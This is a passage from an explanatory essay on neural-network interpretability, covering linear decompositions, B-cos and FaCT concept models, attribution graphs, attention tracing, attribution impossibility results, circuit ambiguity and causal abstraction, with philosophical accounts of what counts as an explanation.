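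| (1.2, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.1 | $3x_1 + x_2 - 4$ | 3.6 + 0.9 − 4 | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1.2 − 0.7 + 0 | 0.5 |

The two inputs are close together and give the same output, but the contribution of $x_2$ changes from 0.9 to −0.7, even though both accounts are exact. Lowering $x_2$ reduces the output on one side of the boundary and raises it on the other, so the output dips to 0.4 in between. In the first row, the constant of −4 is larger in magnitude than any other term, and it is not attributed to either input variable.

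These coefficients hold only within one region, unlike the curves of an additive model, which hold for every input. Such networks are powerful because their formula changes at the boundaries between regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small network that uses three main regions to detect when exactly one of two inputs is present, which no single linear formula can do.

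The number of regions grows quickly as units are added. Sudjianto and colleagues built a network with two inputs and six units that has 22 regions. They also found that large networks often have regions containing a single training example, which they consider a serious problem. One example can support the output at that point, but it gives little evidence about whether the region's coefficients are right.

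If the two bird classifiers had ReLU backbones, we could probably tell them apart by running this calculation on the lake photo alone. The "black wing" activation would have weights on the water pixels in one classifier and on the wing pixels in the other. The contributions would be less reliable than the weights, because each contribution is a weight multiplied by a pixel's brightness. If black is stored as zero, a perfectly black wing contributes nothing, however much the model relies on it. A designer can avoid this by also giving the network each pixel's inverted brightness.

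### Exact at a single point

Modern language models don't have linear regions of this kind, because they multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and value vectors. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains a linear account by fixing one factor in each product (the attention weights, the normalization scales and the gating part of each MLP) at its value for one prompt. The final hidden state is then a sum with one term per token, each a matrix multiplied by that token's embedding.

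In models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the sum matched the real hidden state with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. A few directions account for most of what each matrix does. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these directions correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "one", or to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". Others correspond to tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

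Despite the paper's title, Golden states that the match holds only at the prompt, not at nearby inputs. The function $x^2$ shows why. If we write it as $x \cdot x$ and fix the first factor at 3, we get $3x$. At $x = 3$, this correctly gives 9, but its slope is 3 instead of 6. At $x = 3.1$, it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61.

Exactness at one point is also easy to achieve. For any function $f$ with a single output and any nonzero input $x$, we can choose the weights

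$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w(x) \cdot x = f(x) .$$

The formula above gives each input a share of the output proportional to its square, whatever the network does. Many sets of coefficients can reproduce the output at a single point, but in a ReLU network they have to reproduce it throughout a region, and only one set can do that. Golden's choice has a better basis than this formula because it follows the multiplications the model performs, but its tiny error is not evidence that it is right.

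### B-cos networks

An exact linear map can still be unreadable. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's effective weights look like the objects in a photo. B-cos networks, which date from 2022, change the units so that training encourages this. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, give the output of a B-cos unit as

$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(\hat{w}, x) \rvert^{B-1},$$

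where $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1, the cosine measures how closely the weights and the input point in the same direction, and $B$ is a fixed number greater than 1.

Suppose $B = 2$ and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so it outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Only a unit whose weights line up with the input can produce the largest output, so training for high scores pushes the weights towards patterns in the images.

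For any one image, the cosine factor is constant, so each unit multiplies its input by fixed weights. The units have no added constants, so the whole network reduces to $W(x)\,x$, which attributes the entire logit to the input. Unlike the coefficients of a ReLU network, $W(x)$ can change with every small change to the image.

This matters when we interpret the contributions. Suppose the first entry of the input describes a wing and the second describes the background, and consider the unit with weights (1, 0) again:

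| Wing, background | Cosine | Effective weights | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 + 0 | 1.8 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 + 0 | 3 |

The background contributes zero in both rows, so its direct effect is zero. It still has a total effect, because removing it changes the weight on the wing, which raises the output by 1.2.

### From a logit to concepts to pixels

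FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer of a trained B-cos network. At each position in the image, the autoencoder replaces the hidden state with a sum of concept directions, using only the 16 to 64 most active concepts from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. FaCT discards whatever these concepts miss, so the later layers receive only this sum, and the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. Guide Labs instead adds the missed part back in Steerling.

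Since the earlier layers are also B-cos layers and the autoencoder has no constants, each concept activation is in turn an exact sum of pixel contributions. The same calculation shows how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later layer. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that adding the concept layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, by less than 3% across the networks and layers they tested.

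To check whether each concept responds to similar things in different photos, the team used DINOv2, a separate image model. For each photo, they averaged DINOv2's features over the pixels that contributed to the concept. They then measured how similar these averages were across photos and subtracted the score of a random pixel map. In an intermediate layer of a DenseNet, the resulting consistency score was 0.39 for FaCT's concepts, compared with 0.11 for the network's original channels. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the scores were 0.37 and 0.09.

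In a study, 38 volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the original channels. Seeing the pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on a five-point scale. That gain may be overstated, because the chart covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Different volunteers rated the two versions, so some low scores would have risen by chance.

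FaCT adds pixel maps to an ordinary concept bottleneck. In the toy bird example, it would divide the "black wing" activation of 0.8 among the pixels, so a reader might see that most of it came from the lake. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained FaCT on photos of 200 bird species, they found early-layer concepts for branches, water and land.

FaCT also helps explain misclassifications. One network classified a basketball photo as volleyball, and the logits for the two classes shared several concepts, including the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs. An ordinary pixel map would have highlighted the same areas without separating these concepts.

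However, a clean pixel map for "black wing" wouldn't prove that the background is irrelevant, because the background could change the weights on the wing, as in the B-cos unit above. The paper's main test of the concept contributions doesn't address this, because it deletes concepts and leaves the pixels unchanged. Deleting concepts in order of their contribution lowers the logit faster than deleting them in the order given by other importance measures, which is good evidence for the ranking of concepts.

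The deletion test also revealed a few concepts that are active in every image, and removing them from an early layer destroys much of the network's accuracy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average hidden state. Such concepts can supply a real share of the logit but give a reader no information about the photo.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply a similar idea to language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's MLPs using mostly inactive features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They labeled each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Their transcoders had up to 10 million features for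 an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers fix its attention patterns and normalization scales at the values from the original model's run. They also add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to whatever the features missed. The input to feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is then an exact sum,

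$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight between them. The sum also includes terms for the prompt's token embeddings and for the errors. Each logit splits up in the same way, so a reader can follow contributions from the output back through many features to the prompt.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, and another estimates that the sum is around 92. Together they favour 95. Direct logit attribution would credit only the features at the end of these paths. In a test on 20 prompts, a feature's total influence along all its paths predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct contribution to the logit did.

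A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. The graph also leaves out inactive features, which can matter. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a set of "can't answer" features, and explaining why the model answers a question may require knowing why the latter stayed off.

### How closely the graph matches the model

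The replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the error terms, which contain everything the transcoder misses, like Steerling's remainder. A more demanding test removes the error terms and lets the replacement model compute its own attention patterns. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely token then matched the original's in 50% of cases. Barez and colleagues still cite about 50% in their 2026 survey. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher.

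The features' normalized reconstruction error on MLP outputs was 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. The effect on a graph can be larger, because an error at one layer feeds into later features. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example from the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error terms. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, was 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although differences in models and prompts make the figures hard to compare.

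An error term has no inputs in the graph, so the graph can't show what caused it. When a user sent Haiku a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph contained features for refusing the request but couldn't show what had activated them.

The researchers also tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning. The model therefore does broadly use these paths, though the graph doesn't predict every result.

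Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Some of this agreement is automatic because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, a direct connection between two features is nearly certain to pass this test when attention is fixed. Only the later, indirect effects provide real evidence.

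The replacement model does worst on those later effects. One layer after a change, the original and replacement models responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, the researchers also usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests support a rough account of the mechanism better than they support the individual numbers in a graph.

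### Why the model attended there

Fixing the attention patterns lets the graph show what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence just after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". Their intervention tests can't supply the missing explanation, since those also keep attention fixed.

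Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by splitting up the scores behind a head's attention weights. A score depends on the hidden state at the position that is attending, $x_q$, and the one it might attend to, $x_k$. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ make up $x_q$, and features with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ make up $x_k$, then

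$$x_q^{\top} M x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(u_i^{\top} M v_j) + \text{terms for errors and constants},$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each term is the contribution of a pair of features.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the scores of selected heads, Haiku suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to an option with an active "correct answer" feature. But error terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature, so the explanation went back only as far as the feature itself.

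A third example shows what an account can miss by holding attention fixed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found some heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others that attend to it when the colour doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input used to compute these heads' attention scores changed where they attended and flipped the answer to "No", so the answer depended on where they attended.

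The method has its own limitations. It uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. It also explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. A position's weight depends on how its score compares with those of all other positions, and the researchers have no automatic way to identify which of those positions mattered.

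Other teams are working on the same gap. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies small sets of directions that provably affect where a head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space where a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts, such as one for word categories.

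### Whether the features belong to the model

Attribution graphs also rely on the transcoder's features corresponding to something in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 publicly available transcoders. In late layers, over half of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron in the original MLP. The other features varied more between training runs and didn't respond to small changes in the input as the MLP did.

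A replacement model built from the original neurons also matched the original model's predictions more closely than one built from transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski built it by keeping only the most active neurons at each position and training one linear correction to their output. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to whether the features captured what the model uses, much as it was for the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

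Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. The paper treats each transcoder as an approximation of one MLP layer, so its results may not fully apply to Anthropic's cross-layer version.

*ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons instead of learned features. It holds the nonlinear parts fixed so that the model's output for the chosen prompt is unchanged and the contributions add up. Using neurons avoids the question of whether a second network has learned the right features, but it makes the graph harder to label, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

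Replacing the whole network is difficult in image models too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the late MLP layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every image position. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of reproducing the early processing of image patches.

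### What remains fixed

Extending the sum to the input still leaves unexplained how the network sets the sum's terms. The account of a ReLU network holds fixed which units are on, so it applies to only one region. The explanations from B-cos networks and FaCT hold the map $W(x)$ fixed, although it depends on the image. Attribution graphs do the same with attention patterns and normalization scales. Kamath and colleagues explain part of the attention pattern, but to do so they give up linear contributions through the MLPs. A word or pixel can influence the output through any of these fixed quantities while contributing nothing to the sum, as the background did in the B-cos unit.

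## Must an explanation reach back to the input?

Even attribution graphs, which trace contributions back to the prompt, leave out how the network computed its attention patterns. If every account omits something, an account that covers only the last layer may just omit more. Guide Labs takes roughly this view when it says it doesn't claim that people can understand its whole model. The opposing view is that the backbone does the computation that needed explaining, so an account that omits it hasn't begun to explain the model.

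### When the activations screen off the input

Once the head of a bottleneck model has the concept activations, it has no further use for the photo. In the toy bird classifier, every photo with activations of 0.8 and 0.3 gets a logit of 1.9, whatever else is in the picture. The activations are said to screen off the input $x$ from the prediction $y$. If $c$ stands for the activations, then

$$P(y \mid c, x) = P(y \mid c) .$$

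Barbiero and colleagues make this property central to their account of interpretability. They use the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that screens off everything else, and they argue that anyone checking how a model reaches its prediction can ignore whatever lies outside the blanket. For example, a head that takes ten yes-or-no concepts has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a person could check them all.

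The concept activations determine the logits if the head receives only those activations and always uses the same weights. This no longer holds if a remainder also contributes to the logits. Suppose two prompts produce the same concept activations in a model like Steerling-8B, and the concepts contribute 6.0 to a token's logit. If the remainder contributes 1.0 for one prompt and −1.5 for the other, the logits are 7.0 and 4.5, so someone who knows every concept activation still can't predict the logit without going back to the text.

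Adding the remainder to the blanket solves this only formally. In Steerling-8B, the concepts and the remainder add up to the whole hidden state, and a complete hidden state always screens off the input from whatever the network computes from that state alone. The full state of an image network's third layer also screens off the photo, but nobody would accept a printout of that state as an explanation. Screening off therefore can't justify stopping at one particular layer. Stopping at a concept layer is justified only if the concepts are also readable and correctly named.

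Weights that change with the input cause a similar problem. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the head's parameters belong in the blanket too, and if another network sets them for each input, a reader can't know them in advance. Attention weights and the effective weights of B-cos networks are set this way. As a compromise, Barbiero and colleagues describe models that select their parameters from a fixed memory. A person can then inspect every possible head, although how the model selects one remains opaque.

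Because of leakage, an explanation in words can also lose information that the numbers contain. In the example with cormorants and crows, activations of 0.9 and 0.8 for "black wing" identified the species. These numbers screen off the photo, but the fact that the bird has black wings doesn't, because both species have them.

### Partial explanations and levels of detail

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a worn tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of those has its own causes. Nobody recites the whole history, and someone who mentions only the ice has still explained something about the crash.

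On Lewis's account, "the unit labelled 'black wing' contributed 1.6 to the logit" is an explanation, because the unit's activation helped cause the output. But this standard is easy to meet, since "electricity flowed through the chip" also gives true information about the output's causal history. Lewis recognised that an explanation can be true and still unsatisfactory, for example because it contains very little information, or because the listener already knew it or wanted to know something else. His account therefore lets a partial explanation count as an explanation, but doesn't settle whether this one is good.

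It also defends only the statement about the unit. For the water backbone, "the bird's black wing raised the score" is false, so it doesn't count as partial information about the causal history.

A stronger argument for stopping early is that more detail can make an explanation worse. In *Mental Causation*, Stephen Yablo (1992) imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo calls this proportionality: a good cause includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more. James Woodward, who analyses explanation in terms of what would happen under interventions, has defended a similar idea.

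Many different arrangements of pixels would give a "black wing" activation of 0.8 and the same logit. The activation is therefore the proportional answer to why the head gave this bird 1.9, and the pixels are unnecessary detail. But the activation is not enough to explain why the model recognises cormorants on lakes and misses them on meadows. For the classifier with the water backbone, the proportional answer to that question is the water. The best level of explanation depends on which contrast someone is asking about, and many people who ask about a prediction have a contrast between inputs in mind.

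Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) separates three things people may want to know about a program: the algorithm it follows, how the code implements it, and what happened on a particular run. The weights of a linear head show the algorithm for the last step, and the contributions for one photo are part of the record of one run. Neither would reveal a bug in the code that swapped two columns of concept labels before training. A developer looking for such a bug and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis need different explanations, so an exact sum may suit one and be useless to the other.

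### What the head leaves undetermined

People usually want to learn something about other inputs from an explanation. A doctor who learns why a model called one lesion malignant will use the answer with the next patient. The head of a bottleneck model provides very little of this information by itself.

In the toy bird classifier, the weights are 2 and 1 and each activation is between 0 and 1. The head therefore guarantees that the logit is between 0 and 3. It guarantees nothing else about how photos relate to logits. Take any rule $F$ that assigns each photo a number in that range, and let the backbone output $F(x)/3$ for both concepts. The logit is then

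$$2 \cdot \frac{F(x)}{3} + \frac{F(x)}{3} = F(x) .$$

The same head could belong to a classifier that recognises cormorants, one that recognises lakes or one that responds to the camera's brand. Testing the concept detectors on labelled photos rules out most of these, but that evidence comes from the backbone's behaviour, since the head is the same in every case.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a general reason to care about this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They observe that people almost always want to predict what a system will do in new situations or after more training, not just understand one narrowly defined behaviour at one time. In one of their examples, a child has to decide whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she succeeds by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the two results, she should also succeed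 when one pair shows arrows instead of faces. If she fails, the original explanation was wrong or too broad.

This objection is strong against a head presented alone, but much weaker if researchers have tested the head's concept detectors on a wide range of images, including unusual ones.

### Answers that repeat the question

"The model wrote about finance because its finance concept was active" can sound much like the explanation in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, where a medical candidate says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or sleep-inducing power. The user presumably wanted to know what in the prompt activated the finance concept.

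People can ask "why" again after any answer, as defenders of partial explanations can point out, but after some answers they are still asking the same question. "It has a black wing" makes progress because having a black wing is different from being a cormorant, and a birdwatcher can check the photo and disagree. The finance answer makes less progress if the concept is mainly a summary of what the model is about to write, as it may be in Steerling-8B.

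An explanation that stops at one layer can still be useful when it rules something out. If a model recommends a fund and the largest contribution comes from "Retail Speculative Trading" instead of "Retirement Planning", the user learns something the recommendation alone might not reveal. Longer explanations can also stop at a feature like these. Kamath and colleagues traced a multiple-choice answer only as far as a "correct answer" feature, so going further back doesn't guarantee a more informative last step.

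### Where a label gets its meaning

The most serious objection concerns the words in the explanation. Geiger and colleagues draw on philosophical work about representation to list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

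We can learn from a linear head only how the model uses an activation, such as that the "black wing" activation raises the score for "cormorant". Whether the activation carries information about wings depends on what causes it, and those causes are in the backbone and the photo. We also can't tell from the head whether the activation is mistaken on a given photo, because that requires comparing it with the actual bird.

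Labels can even be backwards without affecting a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues discuss a network that uses concepts such as "zero" and "one" to decide whether a digit is even. Suppose the "zero" unit responds to ones, the "one" unit responds to zeros, and the head has learned matching weights. The network classifies every digit correctly although both labels are wrong. They call this a reasoning shortcut, and say that choosing the right labels requires information beyond the model's predictions.

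The label depends on the opaque part, but this doesn't mean an explanation has to describe how that part works. Someone can test whether a unit responds to black wings by repainting wings, moving birds and hiding body parts in photos, without examining the backbone's weights. The plots of a neural additive model also show responses to inputs without describing the weights. A plot can cover every possible age, but tests on photos can cover only a sample, so the label "black wing" is always a hypothesis, however much evidence supports it.

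An explanation in named concepts must therefore connect those concepts to the input, but evidence about what activates them is usually enough. A full account of the mechanism is necessary only when the question is about the mechanism, such as whether a model contains a hidden routine that ordinary tests would never trigger.

### Why a score for each input is not enough

Giving each pixel or word a share of the output would extend the list of contributions back to the input, but it wouldn't replace the tests. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that shares from complete and linear methods can't reliably show how the model would respond to a change. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus its baseline average, and linear if, in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's share depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside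 the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the possible models can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as large enough ReLU networks can.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and an applicant who earns 50,000 a year wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. The proof then goes as follows:

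1. Choose how the score behaves for incomes near 50,000. It could rise, fall or stay flat.
2. Consider only models that ignore every feature except income. By linearity, income gets the same attribution as it would in a model with no other features.
3. By completeness, that attribution is the score at 50,000 minus the average score over the baseline.
4. The average depends on what the model does at incomes far from 50,000, which step 1 left open. Raising or lowering the curve there produces any attribution at all.

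Here are three such models, with a single baseline applicant who earns 20,000 and straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | Score at 20,000 | Score at 45,000 | Score at 50,000 | Score at 55,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −3 |

Models A and B give income the same attribution, but a higher income would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C behave identically near her income but give it opposite attributions.

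Suppose a rule sees only the attribution and answers "rising" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 3. It is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$. Improving it for one model makes it worse for the other, so it can guarantee at most 50% accuracy on both. The same construction works for a flat curve and a steep one, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that made this kind of inference, treating eligibility rules with attributions near zero as having no effect on the measured survival benefit.

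Real models may rarely be as awkward as the worst case, so the paper also considers a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. This calculation requires baseline inputs that average zero, a condition the paper omits when it states the result. With a single baseline input of 0.8 and $n = 2$, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The rate of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which the user often has no principled way to choose.

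The theorem doesn't apply to several questions. If the model is linear, the attributions show how it responds to changes. The gradient shows how a model responds to a small enough change. And anyone who can run the model repeatedly can try a change and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test a whole photo this way. Knowing which changes are worth trying helps, such as replacing a lake with a meadow.

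The theorem suggests that a longer explanation is not always better. A linear head maps concept activations to logits linearly, so a reader who sees its weights knows exactly how a logit would respond to a change in any activation. Extending the explanation back to the prompt with Integrated Gradients, as Guide Labs does, covers more of the computation but loses this guarantee.

Related problems arise in simpler settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributing the output to single features fails even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that attributing it to groups of features can avoid this problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

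### Several circuits for one behaviour

If scores for the input are unreliable, the remaining option is to explain the backbone itself. This assumes there is one correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example in which the usual test can't find it. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

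Researchers often look for a circuit by deleting parts of a network and checking whether the rest still behaves correctly. Here, the network works perfectly with only A, with only B or with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B. But if we hold A at 0 in the full network, the output still follows the input through B, which wouldn't happen if A were the whole mechanism. Only the circuit containing both units passes all the tests that change one unit at a time.

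It also matters whether the test corrupts components or restores them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in parallel circuits like this one, corrupting one component at a time reveals only the output, because the other path takes over. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time reveals both paths.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

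They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each algorithm's variables might be. A match counted only if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding units in the network affected the output in the same way. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

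These numbers are less damaging than they sound, because many of the circuits are subnetworks that could do the job alone, and the intact network may not work the same way. The network's weights determine every step of its computation. The ambiguity arises when we look for the simple algorithm behind those steps, because several simplifications pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be tolerable if the explanations all support good predictions and control. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make the same predictions.

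Similar evidence comes from pretrained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made a model prefer "Simba" to the correct answer, "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. Across three models, the full group reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed it alone.

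Yavuz measured these reversals by comparing two logits and didn't check the text that the separate subsets produced. Activations from unrelated riddles also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. Still, a researcher who found only one of the subsets might easily have presented it as the mechanism.

Some disagreement between circuits comes from the methods used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from the same model can overlap little when researchers resample the data, but stresses that this doesn't prove the true circuit is ambiguous. More data or a better method might remove the instability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, so at least some can't be alternative descriptions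 of the same mechanism.

Narrower questions about a mechanism can have definite answers even when "how does it work?" doesn't. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims a finite number of experiments can establish. They prove that the results must distinguish the actual mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. No number of ordinary lake photos can distinguish the two bird classifiers, but one meadow photo can.

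He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about the smallest number of attention heads that carry an answer in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other exactly three. Such a claim is either true or false once a threshold is set for how often the heads must succeed in transferring the answer, but it doesn't rule out other sets of heads that would also work.

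### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

Causal abstraction is a more general way to explain a whole network. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a map that translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if interventions on both have matching effects. To test this, the researcher usually replaces the part of the translated state that represents one variable with the same part from a run on another input, translates the result back into a hidden state, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

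Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as we like. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state at every layer.
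- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly speaking, the hidden state still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, the map can return a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm is then attributed to the network even though the map computes it. The remainder in an exact decomposition allows something similar, because calculating it by subtraction makes the sum correct for any choice of labels.

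The experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names and uses it to choose "Juana". With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly even to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

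But the match was poor when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Linear maps also behaved more sensibly, matching well only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map is a reasonable choice if the model stores information linearly, but whether it does may be part of what a researcher is trying to find out.

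Geiger and colleagues, whose account of computation the theorem targets, accept the result. They are willing to say a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map provides a way to control the network. But they hold that some of these claims explain little. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that, as the failure on new names suggests. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even an exact match doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented.

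This reply seems right, and it weakens the demand for a complete explanation. If an explanation is valuable for what it predicts, then reaching back to the input matters only as far as it improves the predictions someone needs. A tested concept layer could do better than a complete but contrived map of the whole network.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg reached a compatible view in 2020, before most of these results. They noticed that researchers kept proving explanation methods unfaithful by finding counterexamples, and predicted that a counterexample could always be found. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so the two must differ for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to use.

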